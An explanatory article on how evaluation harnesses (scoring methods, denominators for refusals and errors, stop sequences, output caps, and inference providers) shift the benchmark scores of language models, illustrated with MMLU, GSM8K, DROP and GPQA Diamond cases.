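# How evaluation harnesses change the measured behavior of AI models

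## What a harness does between the model and the score

An evaluation harness is the software that sends test items to an AI model, collects the outputs, scores them and computes the result. Harnesses produce nearly every published benchmark score. A score is largely a property of the model, but it also depends on how the harness words its request, how long it waits for a reply, where it looks for the answer and how it handles attempts that produced no answer.

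*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) draws on three years of developing a popular open-source harness to warn that seemingly trivial details change both the scores and the conclusions researchers draw from them. In one example, three implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, ranked the same models differently.

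### Harness, scaffold, items and model

The term "harness" has no settled meaning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the evaluation harness, which runs tests from end to end, from the "agent harness" or scaffold, which lets a model act as an agent by handling its inputs and tool calls. But Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out that many people now use "harness" for everything in an agent except the model, so a coding product such as Claude Code counts as one.

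For clarity, "harness" here means the testing software, and "scaffold" means the part of an agent test that gives the model its prompts, tools and turn-by-turn loop. A plain multiple-choice test needs no scaffold. The benchmark supplies the items, which are the individual questions or tasks. On its own, the model only takes in text and produces text.

Confusing the harness's effects with the model's leads to wrong conclusions about models. LatchBio's *when it answers fable 51 is strong* reports that Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, refused 49.3% of the time on the benchmark SpatialBench-Verified under the Pi scaffold, but 16.8% under Claude Code. Someone who had run only Pi would probably have attributed the whole 49.3% to the model. Pi does not always draw more refusals, however. With Opus 5, another Anthropic model, Claude Code drew more refusals than Pi on every benchmark outside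 biosecurity.

Three harnesses come up again and again:

- EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, which Biderman and colleagues describe as an "orchestration library", aims to run any benchmark on any model and leaves the choice of benchmark to the user.
- Stanford's HELM, in full Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, combines standardized datasets, metrics beyond accuracy and public leaderboards, though under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* it has taken no new features or leaderboard results since June 1, 2026.
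- Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* framework, has built-in parts for tool use, multi-turn dialogue and grading by a second model.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI institutes, recommends packages like Inspect over home-made code because they reduce the risk of one-off bugs. The advice is sound, but everyone who uses a shared package also gets its default settings, and can run it for months without knowing what they are.

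### One item on its way to a score

GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions, supplies each question, its four options and the correct letter. The harness puts the question and options into a prompt template, which may also include an instruction to finish with a line such as "Answer: C". There is no standard template. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, looked at four public implementations and found that each used a different one.

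The harness then makes an API call (a request from one program to another) to the provider, the company whose servers run the model. The request includes settings such as the output cap, which is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) the model may generate in one response, often including hidden reasoning. It may also include a stop sequence, a string at which the output ends. The harness also sets a time limit and gives up on the response if it takes longer.

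A model's response usually comes back as some text and some status information, and a harness that handles the status carelessly will misreport what happened. *PeerRank* (2026), a model comparison by the vendor Caura.ai, reports that its own pipeline logged all 110 calls to Claude Fable as successful. Some of those calls had returned refusals with no text, which counted as successes because a server can deliver an empty refusal without any technical fault. The evaluators noticed only after they reran the questions and kept the field that records why the output stopped, which the pipeline had discarded.

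If the call fails, the harness may repeat it. A retry is harmless if the model never received the question, but it draws a new response if the model had already begun to answer. Inspect does not rerun failed items by default, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect eval-retry* reference, while an example command in EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) allows up to three retries per call.

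The extractor, which can be code or a model, then finds the final answer in the output. For a multiple-choice item, it is often a regular expression, a text-matching pattern that looks for something like "Answer:" followed by a letter. The grader compares that letter with the answer key. Open-ended items have no letter to compare, so many harnesses use a judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The harness then has to extract the verdict from the judge's output too.

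Last, the harness averages the results by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of attempts it counts. Even when every item has a verdict, the average can be calculated in more than one way. MMLU covers 57 subjects of unequal size, and Biderman and colleagues report that averaging the 57 subject scores, instead of averaging over all the questions as the official script does, changes the result by several percentage points.

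### Six ways an attempt can end

An attempt is one try by the model at one item. It can end in any of these ways:

- The extractor finds an answer, and the answer is correct.
- The extractor finds an answer, and the answer is wrong.
- The output is malformed: the model finished its response, but the extractor or grader cannot read it. A model may explain at length why the third option is right and never write the letter.
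- The attempt ends in a refusal, either because the model declines or because the provider's safety filter blocks it.
- The output breaks off at the cap or the time limit before any answer appears.
- An infrastructure error occurs, that is, a failure outside the model such as a rate limit, a server fault or a crashed container (the sealed environment in which an agent works).

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what changes when users move from one commercial model version to the next, sorts every response into the same six groups. The groups can be hard to tell apart. For example, a response that is cut off has no final letter, so a harness that ignores the stop reason will classify it as malformed. Some refusals are also appropriate. In one test in *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, the evaluators remove the image that a question depends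 on. Models of the GPT-5 family sometimes returned a well-formed but empty answer with a note that the figure was missing, which the benchmark counts as wrong.

A harness must do something with all six, so it has a rule for each, even if nobody ever discussed it. Inspect is unusual in writing its rules down. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, its pattern-matching scorers mark an output as incorrect when the expected answer format is absent. If a judge's verdict is unreadable, Inspect leaves the item unscored and removes it from the denominator, on the grounds that the fault lies with the judge rather than the model. The institute's *Handling Errors* adds that, by default, Inspect does not treat a block by the provider's filter as an error and scores whatever text exists. An infrastructure error stops the whole run unless the user has told Inspect to continue, in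 which case the failed item goes unscored.

The policy page gives an example run of four items: one correct, one incorrect, one that hits an error during scoring, and one with an unreadable verdict from the judge. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the third item had instead failed while the model was still working on it, and the user had turned on the option to score such partial attempts, Inspect would mark it incorrect and report 1/3, about 17 points lower.

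Other evaluators use different rules, mostly for stated reasons. *JMed48k* counts refusals, unreadable answers and inference errors as wrong, both because a licensing exam measures correct answers and so that every model is scored on the same 12,484 items. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* counts refusals, malformed outputs and cut-off responses as failures but excludes API errors, though none remained because its harness retried every failed call until it succeeded. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses two denominators. For ordinary accuracy, it counts a completed response without a readable letter as incorrect. For its main experiment, which removes the right option to see whether the model will abstain, it calculates rates only from completed, readable responses.

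Epoch AI handles errors differently depending on its purpose. When it compared providers, it retried each item up to three times and scored any remaining error as a failure, since unreliable service was part of what it wanted to measure. For its public benchmark results, it makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score, except in pathological cases.

Sometimes items drop out before any rule applies to them. Epoch AI also notes that, because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Coverage, the share of items on which a model received a score, was therefore 95.4%. A hypothetical score of 70.0% on those 477 problems would fall to 66.8% on the full 500 if the missing ones counted as failures.

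### One run, four scores

A hypothetical run shows how much a score can depend on its denominator. A model is given 200 multiple-choice items. It gets 120 right and 40 wrong, refuses 16, and gives malformed output on 14. The other 10 end in infrastructure errors. No response hits the output cap.

| Attempts in the denominator | Score | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 60.0% | How much of the test did the model, the provider and the harness together get right? |
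| 190, without errors | 63.2% | When the call went through, how often did a correct, readable answer come back? |
| 174, without errors and refusals | 69.0% | When the model was also willing to answer, how often did a correct, readable answer come back? |
| 160, readable answers only | 75.0% | When the extractor found an answer, how often was it right? |

All four calculations have the same numerator, 120 correct answers. *JMed48k*'s rule gives 60.0%. Inspect gives 63.2% when it is set to continue past errors and uses a pattern-matching scorer, provided the refusals contain no letter that happens to match.

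Each of the four scores suits some purposes better than others, and none is the true score. A company that wants to build the model into a product cares about the first two, because an unreadable reply is as useless to its software as a wrong one. A researcher who wants to know how much chemistry the model knows will probably prefer the 75.0%. That figure represents the whole test only if the model would have done equally well on the 40 items without a readable answer, which is often doubtful because refusals tend to cluster in a few subjects and timeouts on long problems. The full score would be 80.0% if the model would have got all 40 right and 60.0% if it would have got none right. The data alone cannot narrow that range. Sampling error on 200 items is much smaller, with a standard error of about 3.5 points.

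If a score of 75.0% is published with its coverage, here 80%, the reader can at least calculate that 120 answers were correct, which isn't possible from the score alone.

### Why one rule for all can still favor some models

Applying the same rule to every model is necessary, but it does not make the comparison neutral, because models differ in how often they fall into each of the six groups.

The clearest example is how a harness counts refusals. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models as judges, using identical prompts on medical material. Haiku refused none of them and Opus refused 5.1%. Sonnet refused 249 of 1,000 calls and gave malformed output on another 168. A harness that counted refusals as format failures would report a failure rate of 41.7% for Sonnet, compared with 22.4% among the calls Sonnet attempted, while Haiku's rate would stay the same.

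The effect on a leaderboard can be very large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 with a fallback, so that a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered whatever Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, the pair scored 93.18% and ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th. The 37.6-point difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the higher score does not measure Fable 5 alone. The same change lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so someone reading only that index would not have noticed the problem.

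Format rules penalize models that follow instructions loosely. Epoch AI gives no points on GPQA Diamond for an answer outside the required form, and three older models scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% that random guessing in the right format would earn. Those scores are very weak evidence of how much science the models know.

Limits on length and time have the same effect on models that write long answers or run slowly. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B, one of OpenAI's downloadable models, needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, so capping every model at that length puts it at a disadvantage. A time limit mainly cuts off a slow model's longest attempts, which are probably on the harder items. If the harness counts those attempts as failures, the model scores lower because it is slow, and if the harness drops them, the model is scored on an easier set of items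 than other models.

One partial solution is to compare models only on items that all of them answered. *JudgeSense* did this with the 187 of its 250 relevance items that all three judges had answered under both phrasings of the prompt, and the estimates barely changed. That is reassuring about those three judges, but the check doesn't cover the 63 items left out.

The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. A second invented model gets 125 of the 200 items correct and 70 wrong, with 2 refusals, 3 malformed answers and no infrastructure errors. It leads the first model 62.5% to 60.0% when all items count, but trails 62.5% to 63.2% when infrastructure errors are excluded from the denominator, and 64.1% to 75.0% when only readable answers count.

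## Asking for the answer and deciding where the text ends

A harness has to get an answer from the model before it can apply any counting rule. A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The harness can use these probabilities to check how likely each fixed option is to follow the question, and take the most probable one as the model's answer. Alternatively, it can let the model write one token at a time and look for the answer in the text. In EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, the person setting up a task chooses between these methods with the `output_type` field. The *Task Configuration Reference* lists `multiple_choice` and `generate_until` among the field's values.

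Comparing probabilities always produces an answer, because a model that writes nothing can't refuse, ramble or reach a length limit. The method also suited early models such as GPT-3, which were trained only to continue text. *Look at the Text* (2024) notes that these models followed instructions so poorly that evaluators often couldn't interpret what they wrote.

### Three ways to score one MMLU question

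In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences in the evaluation code. The leaderboard ran EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted the MMLU creators' original script. Stanford's HELM had a third implementation.

One of the questions asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct option is A, "It damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism". All three implementations showed the model five solved examples, then this question with its four lettered options, then the word "Answer:". The prompts differed in small ways. The original script and HELM named the topic in an opening line, for instance, and EleutherAI's harness didn't. What happened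 next differed much more:

- The original script compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. The model earned the point if A was the most probable of the four, even if it would really have written some other word.
- HELM let the model generate its answer and checked whether it was "A". In Hugging Face's illustration, a model whose most probable next token is "Zygote" gets nothing, although the original script would give it the point if the right letter came ahead of the other three.
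- EleutherAI's harness calculated the probability of each complete answer, the letter followed by the full text of the option.

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three. These are five of them:

| Model | HELM (generated letter) | EleutherAI's harness (full answer) | Original (letter probabilities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.637 | 0.488 | 0.636 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.583 | 0.457 | 0.584 |
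| Falcon-40B | 0.571 | 0.527 | 0.558 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.278 | 0.350 | 0.254 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.256 | 0.333 | 0.262 |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 6.6 points under HELM and 7.8 points under the original script, but trailed it by 3.9 points under EleutherAI's harness. Switching to EleutherAI's harness moved the unchanged Falcon-40B from third place to first.

Full-answer scoring also narrowed the gap between the models. It lowered LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points and raised GPT-NeoX-20B's by about seven. When the weakest models had to name a letter, they did no better than random guessing, which scores 0.25. They probably had some sense of which answer text was right but couldn't connect it to its letter. If so, the letter methods partly tested how well a model could handle the multiple-choice format, which was a strength of LLaMA's.

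A volunteer rewrote the MMLU code in EleutherAI's harness to match the original script, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. Old MMLU scores still circulate without a note of which method produced them.

### Adding up the probability of a long answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated given everything before it. Such products become extremely small, so harnesses add up logarithms instead. In the notation of EleutherAI, the score of option *i* is

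$$S_i = \sum_{j=m}^{n_i-1} \log P(x_j \mid x_{0:j})$$

The option's tokens run from position *m*, right after the prompt, to position *n_i* − 1, and *x*₀:ⱼ is all the text before token *j*. The harness picks the option with the highest score.

The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so every extra token lowers the sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage. As an invented example, suppose each word of the financial-crisis options is one token. Option A has 12 words with an average log-probability of −1.5, for a sum of −18. Option D, "It reduced global use of the US dollar", has eight words averaging −2, for a sum of −16. The harness picks D, although the model assigned A a higher average log-probability per word.

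Dividing each sum by the number of tokens, *n_i* − *m*, reverses the result, since −1.5 is higher than −2. But models split text into tokens differently, so two models that give a sentence the same probability can have different averages. EleutherAI's harness therefore divides by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on the model. It reports the result as `acc_norm`, next to the undivided `acc`. Because these are different measurements, one model's `acc` isn't comparable with another's `acc_norm`.

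*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) shows that dividing by length often over-corrects and favors long answers. Oostermeijer proposes a score that makes an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. This score showed less length bias than either standard method across the benchmarks he tried. On a few benchmarks, the developers of GPT-3 had instead subtracted the log-probability that the option would have without the question, so that an option got no credit for being a common phrase.

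### Why evaluators moved to written answers

Letter probabilities are much less informative for chat models. A chat model may open its reply with "The correct answer is" or with a refusal, so the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first position may poorly predict the answer it then writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that these probabilities heavily misrepresent the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. The problem is worst on sensitive questions, where a model may decline to give an opinion but a harness that reads only letter probabilities will record one anyway.

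Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one Qwen3 model on the same 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three of them gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth used a chat template, the set of markers that frames the user's message and the reply, and read the letter probabilities at the first position after it. This gave 21.1%, which is worse than guessing, because the model didn't reliably put its answer letter in that position.

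No standard correction exists for this. When Verma compared letter probabilities with written answers on other models, the gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so an evaluator who had checked the method only on Mistral would have thought it reliable.

Many commercial models could be scored only on the text they generated. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Mai and Liang explained that they used generated letters because several providers, including Anthropic, did not reveal token probabilities. Claude 3 replied in full sentences until they added "Answer with only a single letter" to its prompt, which made its test slightly different from the other models'. Mai and Liang's scores were within 0.2 points of Meta's for both Llama 3 models but 5.0 points below Anthropic's for Claude 2.1.

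Some of the prompt sensitivity that researchers had attributed to models came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave four open models the science questions of ARC-Challenge under 12 differently worded prompts. When answers were scored by the probability a model assigned to each option, the models' rankings varied widely between prompts, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings. When the models wrote their answers and a judge graded them, the correlation rose to 0.92. The comparison changes both the way of answering and the grader, so it can't show which change helped more.

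### Stop sequences that end a good answer too early

A model without chat training that has seen five solved examples will answer the sixth question and then often make up a seventh, because that is how the document seems to continue. Harnesses prevent this with stop sequences, which are strings that end the output when the model generates them. The chosen string can also occur inside a good answer, which is then cut short.

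Hugging Face ran into this late in 2023 with DROP, a benchmark of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph of text. Soon after Hugging Face added it to the leaderboard, the great majority of models scored below 10 out of 100, including many that did well on the other benchmarks. The metric was F1, which combines the share of the output's words that belong to the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the output.

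Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post attributes the problem to the use of a full stop as the stop sequence. An answer of 12.25 was cut off at "12", and none of the five models that Hugging Face and its partner Zeno examined closely got a single decimal answer right. Models that imitated the format of the examples wrote a correct answer, left a blank line and started a new passage. Generation continued until the first full stop in that passage, and the extra words lowered the score. Better models lost more points this way because they copied the format more closely.

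A separate fault affected whole numbers. For one question the correct answer was 10, and the model wrote "10", two line breaks, and then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The harness normalized this output before comparing it with the answer key:

1. It split the text at spaces and hyphens. Only line breaks separated "10" from "Passage:", so the two stayed together as one piece.
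2. It removed punctuation, which took away the colon but left the piece joined.
3. It converted every piece that was a number into decimal form. The 10 in the answer key became "10.0". The joined piece was not a number, so it stayed as it was.
4. It tidied up the remaining whitespace, which finally separated "10" from "passage", too late for the conversion.
5. It compared the two sets of words. The output contained "10", the answer key contained "10.0", and nothing matched.

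The model got zero for a correct answer. Even without this fault, its F1 score would have been only 0.25, because Hugging Face lists seven distinct words in the normalized output, and matching one of them gives a precision of 1/7 and a recall of 1. If the output had ended at a line break instead of a full stop, only "10" would have remained, and it would have matched perfectly.

Hugging Face tested this by cutting the stored outputs at the first line break, and the new scores correlated well with the models' general performance. But this couldn't restore the missing digits when a model's output had already stopped at a decimal point. In 10% of cases, the correct answer was a decimal and the model had started it correctly, and 40% of the other outputs ended in a number that the full stop might have interrupted. Including those with normalization errors, more than half of the items needed a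 rerun, and the latest full update of the leaderboard had already taken eight years of GPU time. EleutherAI's code also followed the official DROP code closely, so a proper repair required a new version of the benchmark's scoring. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone produced one.

GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, had a similar fault with a different character. The leaderboard's version of the harness stopped at a colon, which many models use to introduce a calculation. A user's forum thread, *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, shows what happened to an answer about average typing speeds. The model first works out that the third speed is 57 words per minute, and then continues:

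| | How the output ends |
|---|---|
| Without the stop sequence | "divide by 3: (47 + 52 + 57) / 3 = 156 / 3", followed by the result and the line "#### 52" |
| With the stop sequence | "we add the three speeds and divide by 3:" |

The final answer, 52, is correct, but it never reached the extractor.

The damage varied greatly between models. In *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight* (2024), ArkaAbacus reported that removing the colon from the list raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 85.8% to 90.9% and Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a variant of it, from 67.8% to 88.9%. This narrowed the gap between them from 18 points to two. Smaug comes from Abacus.AI, ArkaAbacus's own company, so ArkaAbacus had an interest in the result, but the mechanism is clearly visible in the outputs.

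Hugging Face knew about the fault, but it had frozen the harness for a year so that all models would take exactly the same test, and it didn't have the computing power to rerun more than 6,000 of them. It argued that the old code helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so the overall ranking should be fair. The results for the two Llama variants make that hard to accept, because the same colon rule lowered scores far more for models that explain their steps at length.

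Both faults are easy to see in the raw outputs. Many end mid-sentence just before the same character, or a whole type of answer, such as decimals, scores zero. A stop sequence can also fail to end the output. lm-evaluation-harness' *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* warns that a line break written in single quotes in the configuration file becomes a literal backslash followed by an "n". Models almost never write those two characters, so the output continues past the intended end.

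Chat models normally end their replies on their own, so evaluators need stop sequences less than they did in 2023, though they are still available. One of OpenAI's example stop sequences for its Chat Completions interface is "6.", which ends a numbered list after five entries. On a math test, the same string would cut off an answer of 6.5.

### Output caps and models that reason first

Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K with different output caps and left everything else the same:

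| Output cap (tokens) | Responses that hit the cap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

A cap of 256 tokens looks reasonable for a grade-school math problem, but it lowered the model's score by more than 40 points. Extra room beyond 1,024 tokens made no difference. In a follow-up run, raising the cap to 4,096 changed seven of the 1,319 final answers and improved none of them. The average response grew only from 290 to 293 tokens, so a generous cap adds few tokens when most responses end by themselves.

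Reasoning models need a much higher token cap, because the thinking they write before the answer usually counts toward it too. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* documentation, a response can reach the cap before the model has written any visible text. The response then comes back empty, with the status "incomplete" and the reason "max_output_tokens". OpenAI recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

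*The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a token cap affects the GSM8K math scores of Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without written reasoning. With a cap of 256 tokens, the model scored 18.0% with reasoning and 87.5% without. With 512 tokens, the scores were 56.9% and 93.1%, and reasoning only caught up at 2,048 tokens. An evaluator who compared the two modes at 512 tokens would conclude that reasoning makes the model worse at math.

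Nie and colleagues split the accuracy at a cap of *b* tokens into two parts:

$$\text{accuracy}(b) = F(b)\,a_c + (1 - F(b))\,a_t$$

Here *F*(*b*) is the share of responses that finish within the cap, *a_c* is the accuracy of those responses, and *a_t* is the accuracy of the ones that hit the cap. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of the responses finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the rest, 31.8% were correct, because the extractor sometimes found the right number in unfinished reasoning. The total accuracy is 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%. Any harness that records why each response ended can do this calculation. The problems the model finished quickly were probably the easier ones, so the 99.0% is not a measure of its true ability.

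A token limit can lower larger models' scores more, because they may reason at greater length. With a 512-token limit, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 95.5% without reasoning but 18.4% with it, well below the smaller Qwen3-8B.

The right cap on response length depends on the task as well as the model. *DiffAdapt* (2025) gave Qwen3-4B a high cap and found that its longest responses ran to about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested the same model on harder problems. Lowering the cap from 8,000 to 2,048 tokens cut the model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of its responses hit the cap.

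A cap on response length can also change which model scores highest. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), a study on olympiad programming problems, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B did better than OpenAI's gpt-oss models at shorter reasoning lengths. At longer lengths, the gpt-oss models overtook them, while Qwen3 stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens. The ranking at shorter lengths is useful to a buyer who will only pay for short responses, but misleading as a ranking of what the models can do.

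Evaluators sometimes choose a low cap knowingly. *LongBench Pro* (2026) raised a default of 8,000 tokens to 32,000 because thinking models would otherwise have failed many items. *Made in Hungary* (2026), an evaluation of Hungarian language models, kept a cap of 8,192 because its budget did not allow a higher one. It treated unfinished reasoning as an empty answer, which on its MMLU task happened about 997 times per run for the model Racka-4B and 315 times for Qwen3-4B. Some of those outputs were repetitive text that a higher cap would only have made longer, so it is unclear without a rerun how many of Racka-4B's missing answers a higher cap would have recovered.

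*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) checks for cases like this by multiplying the share of attempts that hit the cap by the difference in pass rate between those attempts and the rest. It flags any result of 0.04 or more. The product estimates how much the score would change if the interrupted attempts had passed as often as the others. For Qwen3-8B at 512 tokens, it is 0.626 × 0.672, or about 0.42, ten times the threshold. In the benchmark's own data, only one combination of model and task category reached the threshold, and there the model had produced endless strings of accent marks, a failure of the model that no cap would have fixed.

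Time limits can cut a response short too, and some providers enforce a lower cap than they advertise.

### A dispute over whether the cap was to blame

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses to nearly zero once a puzzle gets large enough. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. A stack of *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, and the models had to list every one. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that such lists could exceed the output limit, in which case the harness had recorded a reasoning failure when the model had only run out of room.

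The objection depends on how many tokens a solution takes. Lawsen first assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at about seven disks, close to where the collapse began. Readers pointed out that models write the final list only once. At ten tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens and 12 disks need about 41,000. Lawsen corrected the paper and acknowledged that most models fail well before the limit. He instead proposed that they choose to stop early, citing an output in which a model writes that it will stop to avoid making the answer too long.

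Apple's researchers replied that the first wrong move comes early, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks, and they removed all stacks of more than 12 disks from the test. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, then repeated the test with up to eight disks and a cap of 30,000 tokens. Accuracy still collapsed. They ran each setup only once, but no response reached the cap, so the cap could not have caused those failures.

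Models that fail to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle may still be able to reason about it. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. The original test measured whether models could write out hundreds of steps without a mistake, which is a different ability from knowing the method.

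### Prompts and temperature on a modern reasoning model

Evaluators also choose the wording of the prompt and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The four GPQA Diamond implementations that Epoch AI compared differ in both. EleutherAI's harness prompts the model to think step by step and uses a default temperature of 0 for models it reaches through an API. OpenAI's simple-evals specifies the exact format of the response's last line and uses a temperature of 0.5, as does Groq's openbench. OpenAI's code for its gpt-oss models uses 1.0.

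When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss at high reasoning effort, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant. With 198 questions, a single run at about 77% has a standard error of three points, and Epoch AI saw variation of the same size when it repeated an identical setup. A real effect of a few points is still possible, but the test showed nothing close to the 15 points that LLaMA-65B lost because of a scoring method or the 21 that Smaug lost because of a colon.

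Smaller models may be more sensitive to changes in the prompt. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five solved examples before each of 1,000 MMLU questions and changed only their order. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% over five orders, and the dataset's original order gave the lowest score. For a large reasoning model on a multiple-choice test, however, a cap on output length that is too low is now more likely to cause a bad score than an awkwardly worded prompt.

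## Choosing the server that runs the model

A harness may not get the high output cap it requests, because the provider's server determines which settings take effect. With an open-weight model, the evaluator also has to choose among servers. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so many companies sell access to it under the same name. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 23 providers for DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. They found that context limits, supported request formats and error messages varied between providers. The team runs AI Ping, a service that routes requests between providers, so it has a commercial interest in such differences.

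### Why one model name covers many systems

Two providers that start from the same weights can differ in several ways:

- The inference engine is the software that loads the weights and generates tokens.
- Providers can store the weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory and money but slightly changes the model's calculations. *compar:IA* (2026), a description of the French government's public arena for comparing models, warns that some providers, notably through OpenRouter, may do this without saying so.
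- An outdated chat template puts the wrong markers around the messages, so the model reads a format it didn't see in training.
- A server may ignore or reject a parameter such as temperature or reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks.
- The server may enforce its own output cap.
- A router such as OpenRouter accepts requests in one format and passes them to many providers. It adds another layer in which a setting can get lost.

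*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) isolated the effect of the engine by running five open models on five engines and a reference implementation, with the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware, and a temperature of 0. The largest gap was on GSM8K, where DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, scored 78.5% on the reference implementation and 61.9% on the Ollama engine.

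Two of Ollama's defaults explain most of that gap. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to the prompt, even though the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points, probably because a model doing math has to repeat the same numbers from line to line. The two gains add up to more than the whole gap, so they must overlap.

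Evaluators can correct defaults like these once they know about them, but rounding is harder to control. Engines add up long lists of numbers in different orders, and each order gives a slightly different rounded total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one ranks higher, and all the text after it may change too. Pape and colleagues found that these effects did not consistently raise or lower scores. On GPQA Diamond, turning off one speed optimization raised the same model's score by 3.5 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points (one question) on llama.cpp.

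In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models kept the order they had on the reference implementation. In the remaining one, on GPQA Diamond, a model overtook a closely matched one by one question. The choice of engine could therefore plausibly explain a two-point lead, but is unlikely to explain a 20-point one.

### The same model from different providers

Epoch AI tested commercial providers by running open models on GPQA Diamond and changing only the provider. The models were gpt-oss 120B at three levels of reasoning effort, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. Epoch AI averaged four runs per setup and found differences between providers for every model. OpenRouter paid for the usage on its platform, though Epoch AI kept editorial control.

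An unreliable connection also lowers these scores, because calls that still failed after three retries counted as wrong answers. If rate limits block a random tenth of the items, a model that would have scored 80% scores 72%, even though the provider is running it correctly. The results therefore aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's published benchmark scores, which follow its other error rule.

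Epoch AI lists the faults it found, and most of them leave a recognizable trace in a harness's log:

| Fault | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|
| Rate limits, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter | An error code, usually 429, and no output, even after the last retry |
| Empty or cut-off responses | A successful call with no text, or with text that breaks off, and a token count well below the cap |
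| An output cap lower than the advertised one | Many responses that break off at the same length, below the cap in the request |
| Timeouts | Calls that end after exactly the time limit, here ten minutes |
| Endless repetition | A token count equal to the cap, and the same passage over and over at the end |
| A reasoning setting that never reached the model | No error, but similar scores and response lengths at low, medium and high effort |

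The lost reasoning setting is the hardest of these problems to notice, because every response looks normal. When gpt-oss ran on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, it did not receive the correct reasoning effort and performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who ran only the high setting would have had no results from the other levels to compare it with.

Li and colleagues warn that a server may return the wrong status code, return an error with no description, or put an error message where the model's text should be. A harness that relies on the status code could then grade the error message as the model's answer.

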